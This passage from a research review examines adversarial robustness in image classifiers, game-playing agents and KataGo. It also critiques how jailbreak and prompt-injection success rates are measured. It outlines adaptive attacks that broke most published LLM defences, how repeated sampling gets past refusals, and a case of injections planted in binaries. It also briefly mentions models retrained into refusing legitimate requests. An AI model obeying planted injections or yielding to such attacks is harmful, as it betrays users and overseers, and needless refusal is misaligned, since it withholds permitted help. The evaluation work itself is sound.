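Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile patterns in the data. The images are all black or all white with slight pixel noise, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. Nakkiran trained a network that fitted 99.9% of its 10,000 training images, including the wrong labels. A simple classifier could withstand changes 90 times larger than the one that fooled this network. The network had been robust after one epoch, so in this case longer training created the vulnerability.

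In a published response, Ilyas and colleagues accepted that some adversarial examples are bugs. They had claimed only that useful but fragile features exist and cause part of the problem, and fixing bugs would not remove that part. They added that Nakkiran's attacks, which did not transfer between networks and from which a new network learned nothing useful, strengthened the evidence for a link between transfer and shared features.

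The share of attacks that exploit bugs depends on how much the attack is allowed to change the image. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* estimates this share by training four more copies of the attacked network from different starting points. If an attack moves the copies' average output about as far as a real change of class would, it is using features that all the networks share, but if it hardly moves their output, it is exploiting a quirk of one network. Among successful PGD attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 39.6% moved the copies by less than a tenth of that distance when the limit was 3/255, but only 0.2% did at the usual limit of 8/255. PGD therefore relies mostly on shared features at 8/255, though Nakkiran's search found many bugs there too.

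Better training can remove some of the bugs. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours parameter settings where small changes barely raise the loss, cut the share at 3/255 from 39.6% to 16.2%. But the average change needed to manipulate shared features stayed at 0.013 per colour value, whereas adversarial training raised it to 0.051. This is good evidence for two separate weaknesses, at least in the networks tested.

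### Many features in shared neurons

Ilyas and colleagues' account concerns patterns in the data. A newer explanation concerns how networks store them. Researchers who study the inside of networks often treat each feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activations, the outputs of its internal units. A layer with n units has room for only n directions at right angles to one another. If most features are absent from most inputs, though, the network can store far more than n by letting the directions overlap slightly. This is superposition, and its cost is interference between features. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, of length one, then the network's reading of feature j is

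aⱼ + the sum over all other features i of aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ)

Suppose a feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 others. An ordinary input that fully activates three of them adds 0.3 to the feature's reading, which the network can learn to filter out. An attacker who activates all 50 by 0.2 adds 1.0, as if the feature were fully present.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in small networks trained to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. When they made each feature rarer, the networks stored more features per unit and became more vulnerable, except for a dip where features formed opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per unit. They could not directly change the amount of superposition in a full-sized image classifier, so they could show only that adversarial training lowered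 an indirect measure of it. This leaves open how much superposition contributes to the vulnerability of real networks.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, which also includes the narrowed image models discussed earlier. They used an artificial task in which they could compute the right answer after any change to the input and exclude changes that altered the true class. When the network had as many internal dimensions as classes, all 1,000 attack attempts failed. With fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded, and PGD's changes closely matched the direction predicted from the overlaps between features, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 is a perfect match, and random directions scored 0).

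The match was looser in image classifiers. When CIFAR-10's ten classes were squeezed into two dimensions, the overlaps between classes had a correlation of 0.89 with the attacks' side effects on the other classes. With ten dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but isn't necessary.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connects this explanation with fragile features. Elimadi gave small networks 30 strong features and 70 faint ones. Adversarial training made the networks drop exactly the 70 faint features at every setting, even where ordinary training kept all 100. The published settings let the attacker make a change at least four times the full strength of a faint feature, which makes the result less surprising. The experiment demonstrates a possible mechanism, but nobody has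 yet confirmed it in a full-sized network.

### What further training should do

If fragile features cause adversarial vulnerability, adversarial training should help where more ordinary photographs would not, because it adds images in which the fragile patterns point to the wrong answer. It should also lower clean accuracy, which fell from 95.3% to 90.8% in Ilyas and colleagues' experiments. They argue that robust training also needs more data, because a model that gives up the fragile patterns can learn less from each image. If so, the data shortage that Schmidt and colleagues described is partly a result of fragile features rather than a rival explanation.

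Superposition leads to a similar prediction for a different reason. Gorton and Lewis suggest that ordinary training reduces the average interference on the training data, whereas adversarial training reduces the worst interference that an attacker can arrange. More ordinary training could therefore make the average very small without reducing the worst case. If superposition is the main cause, robustness also requires the network to store fewer features or have more units. Some standard training practices might even increase vulnerability. When Stevinson and colleagues increased weight decay, a common setting that keeps parameters small, the network's internal data occupied 6 effective dimensions instead of 29, and the correlation between overlaps and attacks rose from 0.14 to 0.79. That correlation describes the structure of the attacks, however, and a higher value doesn't by itself mean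 that more attacks succeed.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, give another reason to doubt that scale is enough. They estimated how many dimensions are spanned by all the images that a network confidently assigns to one class. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the estimate was about 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions, while real photographs of a class spanned about 10 by the same measure. A region with that many dimensions passes close to almost any image. CLIP, despite its huge training set, was similar, with more than 135,000 of 150,528 dimensions, and the result was no different when the text was gibberish instead of a real description. Across 18 networks, those whose regions had fewer dimensions were more robust. The method finds these images by starting from random noise, which probably accounts for some of the measured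 spread.

A defender of the undertraining view can reply that adversarial training works by supplying missing examples, so the problem was still poor coverage. That part of the dispute is about what to call undertraining. The two sides disagree in substance about whether ordinary examples alone would eventually be enough. They are enough in Schmidt and colleagues' task but never in the cat and dog example above. Experiments are needed to tell which case is closer to real photographs, and the answer probably differs between patterns.

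### Simulated robots that lose to a fallen opponent

In all these experiments the attacker edits the input directly. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) asked whether an opponent in a game could have the same effect just by how it moves. Their victims were policies, networks that choose an agent's actions from its observations, for games between two simulated robots. In You Shall Not Pass, a two-legged runner tries to get past a blocker to a finish line. Kick and Defend is a penalty shoot-out. In the two sumo games, one for two-legged robots and one for four-legged robots, a player wins by staying up after the other has fallen. Other researchers had trained the victims by self-play for 680 million to 1.36 billion timesteps, the brief intervals at which each robot chooses its next movement.

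Gleave and colleagues froze each victim and trained an adversary against it for 20 million timesteps, less than 3% of the victim's training. The adversary had no access to the victim's parameters and was rewarded only for winning. In You Shall Not Pass, the runner lost 47% of its games to its normal opponent and 86% to the adversary. The adversary never stood up from its contorted position on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched.

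The attack worked less well in sumo. A player that falls over loses at once, so the adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games against two other victims, less than the best normal opponents did. It did much worse in four-legged sumo. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the adversary controlling fewer joint positions, 15 instead of 24, though four-legged robots may also be harder to topple.

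To check whether any strange opponent would have confused the victims, the team tried one that moved at random and another that lay limp. Both won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and sumo. In Kick and Defend they won as many as 30% to 50%, so strangeness alone explains more of the failures there.

### Blinding the victim

Gleave and colleagues ruled out physical blocking as the explanation for the adversary's 86% win rate by hiding the adversary from its victim, the runner. They replaced the part of the runner's input that describes the adversary's position with a fixed value typical of the start of a game, and changed nothing else. The adversary could still get in the runner's way. If it had been winning by obstruction, a runner that couldn't see it should have done no better, and probably worse.

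| Opponent | Opponent's wins when the runner can see it | Opponent's wins when the runner can't see it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal blocker | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% at most |

Blinding the runner made it do worse against the normal blocker, but it won 99% of the time against the adversary. So the adversary had been winning by influencing what the runner observed. The other games showed a similar but less clear pattern. Gleave (2020), in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, compares the result to rock-paper-scissors, because the best policy depends on the opponent. The control doesn't show that a blind runner is safe, because nobody trained a new adversary against it. It also doesn't rule out undertraining, because a runner that had never learned to deal with a fallen opponent would also do better without seeing one.

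The victims' activations provide some evidence on that point. Gleave and colleagues fitted a statistical model to activations recorded in games against a normal opponent, then measured how likely the activations in other games were under that model. The adversary induced the least likely activations. This fits the idea of thin coverage, since the adversary's postures put the network into states that were rare in normal play. But the random opponent induced activations that were only slightly more likely, and it hardly ever won in You Shall Not Pass. Unfamiliar input was therefore not enough to defeat the runner. The adversary had found particular postures that made the runner fall, as one would expect of an adversarial vulnerability.

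Training the runner further against the adversary cut the adversary's success rate from 87% to about 10%. Although the team mixed in games against the normal blocker to keep the runner from forgetting how to play it, the runner lost 57% of those games, up from 48%. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the original runner may have relied on features that help in normal play but are easy to manipulate, as in Ilyas and colleagues' account. A new adversary trained against the improved runner won at least as often as the first had, but it won by tripping the runner, so the extra training seems to have removed some of the confusion.

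Wang and colleagues noted that the robots in this earlier work played well below human level, so the result might have reflected weak policies rather than a general flaw in self-play. In these games, an adversary can also often win by changing the victim's behavior only slightly. Other researchers had argued that games become less like rock-paper-scissors as players improve, so such an adversary would be hard to find against a very strong player. Wang and colleagues chose Go because self-play had already produced superhuman programs there. The success of the cyclic attack on KataGo rules out low playing strength as the general explanation, but a strong program can still have a gap in its training.

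## The view that many reported failures come from the test

Some researchers attribute many reported failures to the test rather than the model, without denying that models have real weaknesses. They argue that many published attack success rates are poorly measured, and that a gap between two rates may reflect a difference between the tests. A bad judge can inflate the rate by counting harmless answers as failures, and a weak attack can lower it by missing real failures.

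### Comparing two attack success rates

Chouldechova and colleagues make this case mainly with jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a chatbot to comply with a request it should refuse. They treat the attack success rate measured in a test as an estimate of the attack success probability, α, just as the survival rate in a medical trial is an estimate of the survival rate in a wider population. To define α, a tester has to specify what counts as success, what range of harmful requests the test is meant to represent, and what the attacker may do.

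Comparing two rates is meaningful only if the probabilities they estimate are comparable, a condition Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence. A trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would fail this condition, no matter how many patients took part. Comparing the best of many attempts with a single attempt also fails it. Comparisons between topics can fail it too, because the requests may differ in severity. If a model complies with more requests about adult content than about hate speech, the adult-content requests may have been milder.

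The other condition, measurement validity, is that each reported rate accurately estimates its own α. A rate can fail this condition because the test requests aren't really harmful or because the judge misclassifies the answers. Collecting more data doesn't fix either fault, since both push the result in the same direction every time. Running an identical test on both models doesn't help either, because the same judge can make different mistakes on each.

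### How a judge's errors change the result

A judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that it marks as successful. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unsuccessful attacks that it wrongly marks as successful. If the attack really succeeds with probability α, the attack success rate (ASR) that the tester should expect to see is

E(ASR) = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

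Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which an attack succeeds half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. The reported rates are nevertheless 0.60 and 0.46. The following error rates produce those figures:

| | TPR | FPR | Judge's accuracy | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 80% | 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.60 |
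| System B | 0.76 | 0.16 | 80% | 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46 |

System B looks 14 percentage points safer only because the judge is more likely to label an answer harmful when it comes from system A. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal this.

A faulty judge can also mislead someone who is testing for undertraining. Suppose the developer of system A retrained it until the attack never worked. With α at zero, the formula gives a reported rate equal to the false positive rate, 30%. The developer might conclude that half of the original failures remained after retraining, when none did.

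A tester who knows both error rates can solve the formula for α:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For system A this gives (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.5, and for system B it gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.5. The tester needs human labels for a sample of answers from each system, including some that the judge marked as harmless. If the judge is close to guessing, TPR and FPR are nearly equal, so the denominator is close to zero and the result cannot be corrected.

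Judges can make more errors on some models than on others. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a report by Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) that two different judges often misclassified one of Claude 2.1's safe ways of responding as harmful, but rarely made this error with other models. In the same experiments, changing the judge reversed the ranking of two models. The attack's success rate was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with a ChatGPT judge.

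*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measures judges' errors directly. The experimenters ran five attacks on four open-weight models and used one automated judge to select answers that looked harmful. People then rated 6,642 of those answers and found 1,437 (22%) harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers, but the counts fit its statement that more harmful ratings were rarer.) On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four other judges did only slightly better than chance on average.

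Those four judges had an unusually hard task because another judge had already classified every answer in the sample as harmful. The sample therefore left out plain refusals, which are easy to classify. The four judges would be more accurate across all of a model's answers, but a study counts the answers that look harmful as successes, so errors on them matter most. The human raters marked an answer as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if the instructions it gave wouldn't work. A stricter definition would have left fewer successes.

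Attacks that make many attempts are especially likely to trigger the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand, a thousand harmless answers have a 63% chance of producing at least one false success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are actually harmful. This corrects for false successes but not for missed ones. In the example above, the judge's precision is 75% for system A and about 83% for system B, so the corrected rates would be 0.45 and 0.38. Both are below the true rate of 0.5, and system B still looks safer. The correction is useful for spotting an inflated rate, but a fair comparison has to account for both kinds of error.

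People can also deliberately manipulate a language model that is acting as a judge. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found that how well the judge resists depends heavily on which model it is and how its instructions are worded. A study that reports only that "an AI judge" scored the answers therefore omits two details that could change its result.

### Test requests that break no rule

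If a test's questions are wrong, its results can mislead even when the judge is perfect. Chu and colleagues (2024) wrote 160 requests meant to violate AI companies' usage policies, ten for each of 16 categories. Without any attack, the models they tested complied with between 31% and 52% of the requests overall, and with 80% to 94% in some categories. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were harmless, which partly explains the high rates. One in the adult content category asked for tips on using adult dating apps.

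They checked the ten requests about political activities against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. Complying with one would have clearly violated the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed. Several asked whether the model could do something the policy forbids, such as producing campaign material, without giving the details it would need to do it. A model could answer "yes, tell me more" without breaking any rule. In the sample answers Chu and colleagues published, Llama 3 refused the one clearly prohibited request.

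A model that refused that request and answered the other nine would have an attack success rate of 90% in this category. Chu and colleagues reported a rate of over 80% there for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and took it as evidence that the companies' safeguards were failing despite an explicit ban. The audit shows that invalid requests can account for most of a high score, though it is too small to establish how common the problem is in other test sets.

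Flawed test requests can also make retraining look more useful than it is. If a developer trains the model to refuse everything that resembles the test, the attack success rate will fall, but partly because the model now refuses legitimate questions in the test.

These criticisms apply to rates and comparisons, not to an individual harmful answer that a person has checked. Chouldechova and colleagues accept such an answer as an "existence proof".

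### The Go program that passed too early

The first attack on KataGo led to a dispute over what should count as a failure, even though every game had a definite score. A game of Go ends when both players pass in succession. Human players then agree which stones are dead, meaning they could not escape capture, and remove them. Computer programs usually play under the Tromp-Taylor rules, which need no such agreement because they treat every stone still on the board as alive. An empty area counts for a player only if no enemy stone borders it.

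Wang and colleagues' first adversary, the pass-adversary, exploited this rule. It secured one corner and left stray stones across the rest of the board, where KataGo was far stronger. KataGo could have captured these stones but passed instead. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game, and KataGo got no points for the areas that contained stray stones. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, which means KataGo chose moves directly from its network's output without looking ahead. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

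Wang and colleagues examined 250 games. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of them, and won the three in which it didn't pass. After its last move before passing, it estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% and predicted a win by 134 points on average, but it was one move away from losing by an average of 86 points.

In the online discussion *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, several Go players objected that KataGo had won these games, since people would have removed the stray stones. One argued that KataGo was right to pass because it was winning and had nothing more to gain. On this account, the testers trapped KataGo by scoring it under rules it hadn't learned, which would clearly make the measurement invalid.

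Wang and colleagues replied that KataGo lost under rules it was trained and configured to use. Its developer had trained it on many sets of rules and gave the network the current set as an input. The version of Tromp-Taylor used in the attack was at least as common in training as any other set. The developer estimated that it made up a few percent of the training data, or 10% to 20% counting versions with irrelevant differences. KataGo also has options that make it pass more readily, as human players expect, but Wang's team had turned them off.

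KataGo would have lost the published games under its training rules too. The critics' better argument was based on a detail of those rules. In training, KataGo didn't have to capture stray stones inside territory surrounded by a "pass-alive" group, which the opponent could never capture even if its owner passed on every turn. One critic concluded that the attack relied on a change of rules, but withdrew the claim after looking up the definition, because KataGo's groups in the published games were not pass-alive.

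This settles the objection about the rules, but not how much the attack matters. Another participant argued that such positions are rare in self-play and look like ones where passing is safe, so the network may have had little chance to learn to tell them apart. Wang and colleagues similarly conjecture that these games were very different from the ones KataGo had seen in training. If so, the pass attack exposed a gap in KataGo's training coverage.

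The participant also pointed out that hardly anyone uses KataGo without search. With 8 visits per move, the adversary's win rate fell from 100% to 15%. A more compute-intensive version that simulated KataGo's search won 88% of games at 8 visits but only 8% at 16. According to a second-hand report in the discussion, KataGo's developer could not reproduce the attack once the program used even a tiny amount of search, which is hard to reconcile with the 88% figure unless the developer tried only the simpler version. The 99.9% win rate is therefore a sound measurement of how KataGo's network plays without search under Tromp-Taylor rules, but it is weak evidence of how the program plays in normal use.

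Wang and colleagues then tested whether passing was the cause by adding a hard-coded rule that stopped KataGo from passing as long as it had a legal move outside its own pass-alive territory. With the rule, KataGo won all 1,000 games against the pass-adversary. This is a good control because it restricted only KataGo's passing and left the network unchanged. The rule hardly weakened KataGo in normal play, as the modified program won 456 of 1,000 games against the original without search.

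The fix also created a new weakness. Go has standoffs, called seki, in which whichever player moves first loses stones, so both should leave the area alone. In one such position the original KataGo passed and won by 8.5 points, but the modified program had to play on and lost by 25.5. Another adversary learned to set up these positions. The team ran it against the original as well and found that it beat only the modified program, which showed that the fix had caused the failure. The team found the cyclic attack by training against the modified program, but that attack also beat the original, so the fix was not the cause.

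A passing rule caused a problem again in *Iterated adversarial training*, a later paper by the research organisation FAR AI. The paper describes attacks on a version of KataGo that had gone through nine rounds of training against adversaries. One attacker, the stall-adversary, passes in the first few moves and later wins by surrounding a ring of stones. It won 91.5% of games when KataGo used 512 visits, and 5% at 4,096. When KataGo plays White, it could win immediately by passing in response to the opening pass, because White gets a few points for moving second. A default setting called conservativePass prevents this, and the stall-adversary loses if KataGo's operator turns the setting off.

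The 91.5% therefore applies to KataGo with that setting on. FAR AI expects that if the setting had been off during training, the adversary would have learned some other way to win. That is plausible, since KataGo lost to the cyclic attack after the team blocked the pass attack. Testing it would require training a new adversary with the setting off.

### Attacks that are too weak to find the failure

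A test can also miss real failures. With image classifiers, the usual reason is gradient masking. The defence leaves misclassified inputs as close to the original image as before, but PGD and similar attacks no longer have a usable gradient to find them.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence can leave an attack without a useful gradient. Some defences process the image with a step that has no usable gradient, such as rounding its values. Others alter the image at random, so the gradient from a single run is mostly noise. Others repeat a calculation so many times that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes enormous.

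Small changes to the attack can overcome these obstacles. If a processing step barely changes the image, the attacker can keep the step when computing the model's answer but ignore it when computing the gradient. If the defence is random, the attacker can average the gradient over many runs. Athalye and colleagues found that seven of nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, relied on the gradient being useless to the attacker. They stayed within the limits each defence's designers had set for the attacker and defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. Accuracy under attack fell to between 0% and 9% for the six.

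They also list signs that an attack isn't working properly. A tester can turn them into five checks:

- An attack that takes many small steps should succeed at least as often as one that takes a single step.
- An attack that can read the model's parameters should do at least as well as one that can't.
- With no limit on the size of the change, an attack should always succeed, since it can turn every picture into the same plain grey.
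- Random sampling should not find errors where the gradient-based attack finds none.
- Raising the limit on the change should noticeably raise the success rate.

Most of the checks give the attacker more knowledge or freedom. A stronger attacker can still do everything a weaker one can, so if it does worse, the attack is failing to use its added options. Athalye and colleagues warn that the checks may not catch every case.

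Results from *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) show how the checks work in practice. The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 images that each of four networks classified correctly. Attacks use the usual 8/255 limit except where marked. Feature Scatter is a published defence.

| Training | No attack | One-step attack | PGD | PGD at twice the limit | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
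| Ordinary | 93.0% | 28.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Against a one-step attack | 78.0% | 73.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Against PGD | 66.0% | 35.0% | 29.5% | 8.0% | 27.5% |
| Feature Scatter | 87.0% | 71.5% | 67.5% | 61.5% | 39.0% |

The network trained against a one-step attack looks the most robust of the four when tested only with that attack, but PGD fools it every time. Gomes found that in networks like this the loss rises sharply very close to the image and then falls again, so a single long step overshoots the errors. Another network trained this way, with a larger limit, classified 71% of clean images and 88.5% of attacked ones correctly. A working attack can't make a model more accurate, so that result alone showed that the attack wasn't working.

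Feature Scatter's overstated robustness is harder to detect. An attack with no limit on perturbation size succeeded on every image, as it should, and an attack that didn't use the gradient did about as well as PGD. The clearest warning was that doubling the limit lowered accuracy by only 6 points, compared with 21.5 for the network trained against PGD. AutoAttack then confirmed that Feature Scatter was much less robust than it had appeared under PGD.

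Gradient masking is a particular danger in experiments that retrain a model to see whether a failure disappears. The network trained against the one-step attack seemed to have filled a gap in its training, but it had only learned to defeat that attack. If the attack's success rate falls after retraining, the experimenter therefore has to run these checks, or a stronger attack, before concluding that undertraining caused the original failure.

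Carlini and colleagues turned such lessons into a checklist in 2019. Among other things, they ask testers to try several kinds of attack, including some not used in training, to report results at a range of limits, and to design at least one attack for the specific defence (an adaptive attack). They also warn that the items are "neither necessary nor sufficient" and that following them blindly may do harm. *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) illustrates the risk. An appendix goes through the checklist item by item, but the entry for stating a precise threat model mostly lists things the defence doesn't use, including masked gradients, and doesn't say what the attacker may do.

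Adaptive attacks take a lot of work because the tester has to understand each defence and often rebuild it. Carlini and colleagues report that in the study of the 2018 defences, rebuilding them took five times as long as attacking them. The attacks have usually succeeded. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-examined another thirteen published defences, and all of them failed, according to the short history in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026). The 2020 paper says that some of the techniques may still improve robustness, but that their designers hadn't run a test strong enough to show it.

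### Recent tests of language-model defences

Researchers working on language models have repeated many of these mistakes. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions that a third party hides in material the model reads). Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. They had typically used a fixed list of old attacks, or a general-purpose attack with little computing power. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and used much more computing power, the success rate rose above 90% for most defences. For two defences that work by changing the prompt, it rose from as low as 1% with a fixed set of attacks to over 95%.

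The team checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they weren't exploiting the scoring, so the judge errors described earlier probably don't explain the increase. The original figures may have been accurate for the weak attacks behind them, but it was a mistake to treat them as evidence about a determined attacker. Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing power that would take. They tested the defences on different tasks, so they caution against using the results to rank them.

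Other re-evaluations have reached similar conclusions. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) re-examines a defence that looks for signs of a jailbreak in a model's internal activations. It describes an earlier case in which three changes to the original test attack raised its success rate to 100% on both released models.

Even a test that includes adaptive attacks can miss a weakness. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) studies defences against model inversion, in which an attacker uses a trained model to reconstruct private training data such as faces. Struppek and colleagues (2024) had tested one such defence against several variations of the attack, including one that changed the loss function and another that changed the step size. They had not tried those two changes together, and the combination exposed a vulnerability.

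## Does a deliberate search find more than chance does?

If a chatbot gives a forbidden answer once in every fifty tries, anyone who asks fifty times will probably get one. A jailbreak tested with fifty tries per request would then look successful even if it had no effect. An attack should be credited only with failures beyond the chance baseline, which is the failure rate that random or harmless changes produce when nobody is searching for failures.

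### What the baseline has to match

The random changes should stay within the attacker's limits and leave the right answer unchanged. The number of tries per input, the judge, and the rule for combining the tries into one result should be the same as for the attack.

The earlier model answered 800 of 1,000 inputs correctly and lost 360 of those answers under attack. Suppose random changes, with the same limits and number of tries, make it lose 120. If the attack also broke those 120, only the other 240 can be attributed to the search, and counting only those lowers the attack's success rate from 45% to 30%. The tester has to keep results for each input to know whether the attack and the random changes broke the same ones.

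If random changes cause nearly as many failures as the attack does, the model is unreliable on inputs of that kind and the search adds little. This suggests undertraining, unless the judge is wrongly marking sound answers as failures in both runs. If random changes cause more failures than the attack does, the attack is probably faulty.

A large excess points to an adversarial vulnerability but doesn't show its cause. A gap in the training data gives the same result if random changes seldom produce the missing kind of input. Even an image model with a single flat decision boundary can pass a test that uses random changes of the same size as the attack. In the earlier CIFAR-10 example, the nearest error was at distance 0.23, but a random change of that length typically moves the image only about 0.004 towards or away from the boundary. Testing whether the errors are unusually placed requires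 larger noise and the half-space formula.

### How repeated tries raise the success rate

Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt may get a refusal on one try and an answer on the next. Suppose a prompt succeeds with probability p on each try and the tries are independent. It fails once with probability 1 − p, and K times in a row with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance of at least one success is therefore

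1 − (1 − p)^K

If a prompt gets a forbidden answer 2% of the time, the chance of getting at least one in 50 tries is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 0.64. The table shows how quickly small probabilities add up.

| Success rate per try | At least once in 50 tries | In 200 tries | In 392 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 18% | 32% |
| 1% | 39% | 87% | 98% |
| 2% | 64% | 98% | over 99.9% |

Chouldechova and colleagues point out that an attack success rate usually measures the share of goals an attacker achieved, not the share of attacks that worked, so a tester can raise it by allowing more attempts at each goal. Their main example is a comparison by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues (2023) of two jailbreak methods against Llama 2 13B, an open-weight chatbot from Meta. Huang's team reported a success rate of 0.89 for its own method, which varies the settings that control how the chatbot picks its words,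 and 0.31 for an older method that searches for text to add to the prompt.

For each request, the newer method collected 392 answers, eight from each of 49 settings. A scoring model picked the answer that looked most harmful, and the judge rated that one. The older method got a single answer per request. With 392 tries, a request that succeeds only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once, so we can't tell from the two figures which method is better. For a closer comparison, Chouldechova and colleagues suggest scoring the older method on the best of 392 versions of each prompt, since its search had produced as many as 500.

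They then tested whether the settings mattered. Using two sizes of Llama 2 and the same 100 requests, they collected 49 answers per request at every setting. The success rate was about 0.2 at almost every setting when they scored a single answer, but when they scored the best of 49, it rose as the settings made the chatbot's wording more random.

Because the formula applies to each request separately, the best-of-49 rate can rise while the average stays the same. Suppose that at a setting with little randomness, 20 of 100 requests always succeed and 80 never do. The average is 20%, and extra tries change nothing. At a more random setting, the first 20 might succeed 80% of the time and the other 80 might succeed 5% of the time. The average is still 20%, but with 49 tries about 93 of the 100 requests succeed at least once. Chouldechova and colleagues found this kind of shift in their data.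 Many requests became less likely to succeed, while others went from almost no chance to a small one.

### Asking the plain question fifty times

The large study by Chu and colleagues, whose test requests the previous section examined, has the same problem. They gave each of 17 jailbreaks about 50 tries per request but tried the unaltered request only once as a baseline. For Llama 2 7B, that baseline was 0.31.

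Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, using a setting that made the model's wording very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best jailbreak in the original study had scored 0.88 on this model, and most of the others had scored below 0.6. By these figures, most of the jailbreaks did worse than repeating the unaltered request.

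Chouldechova and colleagues caution that they didn't have the same judge, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable, although they expect the judges to agree on most answers. The judge's mistakes also add up over fifty tries, and many of the requests were harmless. The 0.83 is therefore a poor estimate of how often Llama 2 does something harmful, but it is more useful as a baseline for the jailbreaks, which started from the same requests and also had many tries.

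The result shows that the problem lies in the model rather than the jailbreaks. Because the model refuses only most of the time, someone willing to ask fifty times can still get the answer, even if the developer blocks all 17 jailbreaks. Chouldechova and colleagues want anyone who scores a new jailbreak on the best of many tries to show that it clearly beats simply repeating the request. They also suggest a harder baseline that makes a random change to the prompt on each try.

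### Baselines in recent tests

A tester can avoid some of this confusion by publishing both the share of attempts that succeed and the share of scenarios in which any attempt succeeds. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives both rates for Beam, an open-weight model from the AI company Reflection. The security firm Gray Swan ran an automated attacker that made up to 200 attempts at each scenario, such as getting help with a particular kind of cyberattack. Attempts rarely succeeded in any area, but the attacker broke most of the scenarios outside biology and chemistry. In those two areas, it broke fewer than half.

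Those results are compatible, since a 1% success rate per attempt would be enough to break 87% of scenarios in 200 attempts. The rate per attempt shows how much effort an attacker needs, and the rate per scenario shows how likely a persistent attacker is to succeed. Neither rate is a chance baseline, which would require Gray Swan to repeat each plain request 200 times.

*JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses repeated tests to limit the effect of chance on the attack's score. It tests Jev, a commercial decision model that sometimes answers the same question differently. For each question, an automated search tried up to 1,024 altered versions with one method, or up to 256 with the others, and kept the best. Jev then answered the original and the altered version three times each. A question counted only if Jev got the original right at least twice, and the attack succeeded only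 if Jev got the altered version wrong at least twice.

The new calls matter because a search that keeps the best of many tries may keep a version that Jev got wrong only by chance. A chance error is unlikely to recur in two of three new calls. Jev was wrong in 4 of 2,388 calls (0.17%) on the unaltered questions, whereas the attacks reversed 46.3% of its correct decisions. Random variation in Jev's answers therefore explains almost none of the attacks' success.

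Sending an identical question again doesn't show how Jev responds to harmless changes, though, or how much the search contributed. Hu and colleagues compared the attacking program's first altered version with the one it chose after a full search, using a sample of 465 question and attack method pairs. The first version succeeded 13.1% of the time and the final one 43.2%. Attacks that ended within the first 24 queries, roughly one round of the search, already accounted for a 29.0% success rate. So about half of the gain seems to have come from trying more versions, before the program could learn much from Jev's responses. Even the 13.1% is not a chance rate, because most first proposals were deliberate attempts to mislead.

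A group of models also checked whether each change left the right answer intact, and kept 5,586 of 7,802 altered questions. For one method, which adds options meant to be tempting but wrong to a menu, this review lowered the success rate from 38.4% to 8.3%, mostly because the new options were often correct too. The rule for combining results also matters here, since at least one of the twelve methods worked on 91.5% of the questions that Jev normally got right.

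*When Binaries Talk Back* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tests language models that help analysts examine suspicious software, whose author can plant a prompt injection in it. Santos-Grueiro built a clean version of each test program, an adversarial version and a version with harmless added content, and checked that they behaved alike when run. In a test with 20 new programs and two models, the models proposed the planted unsafe action in 35 of 40 adversarial cases and in none of the 40 clean ones.

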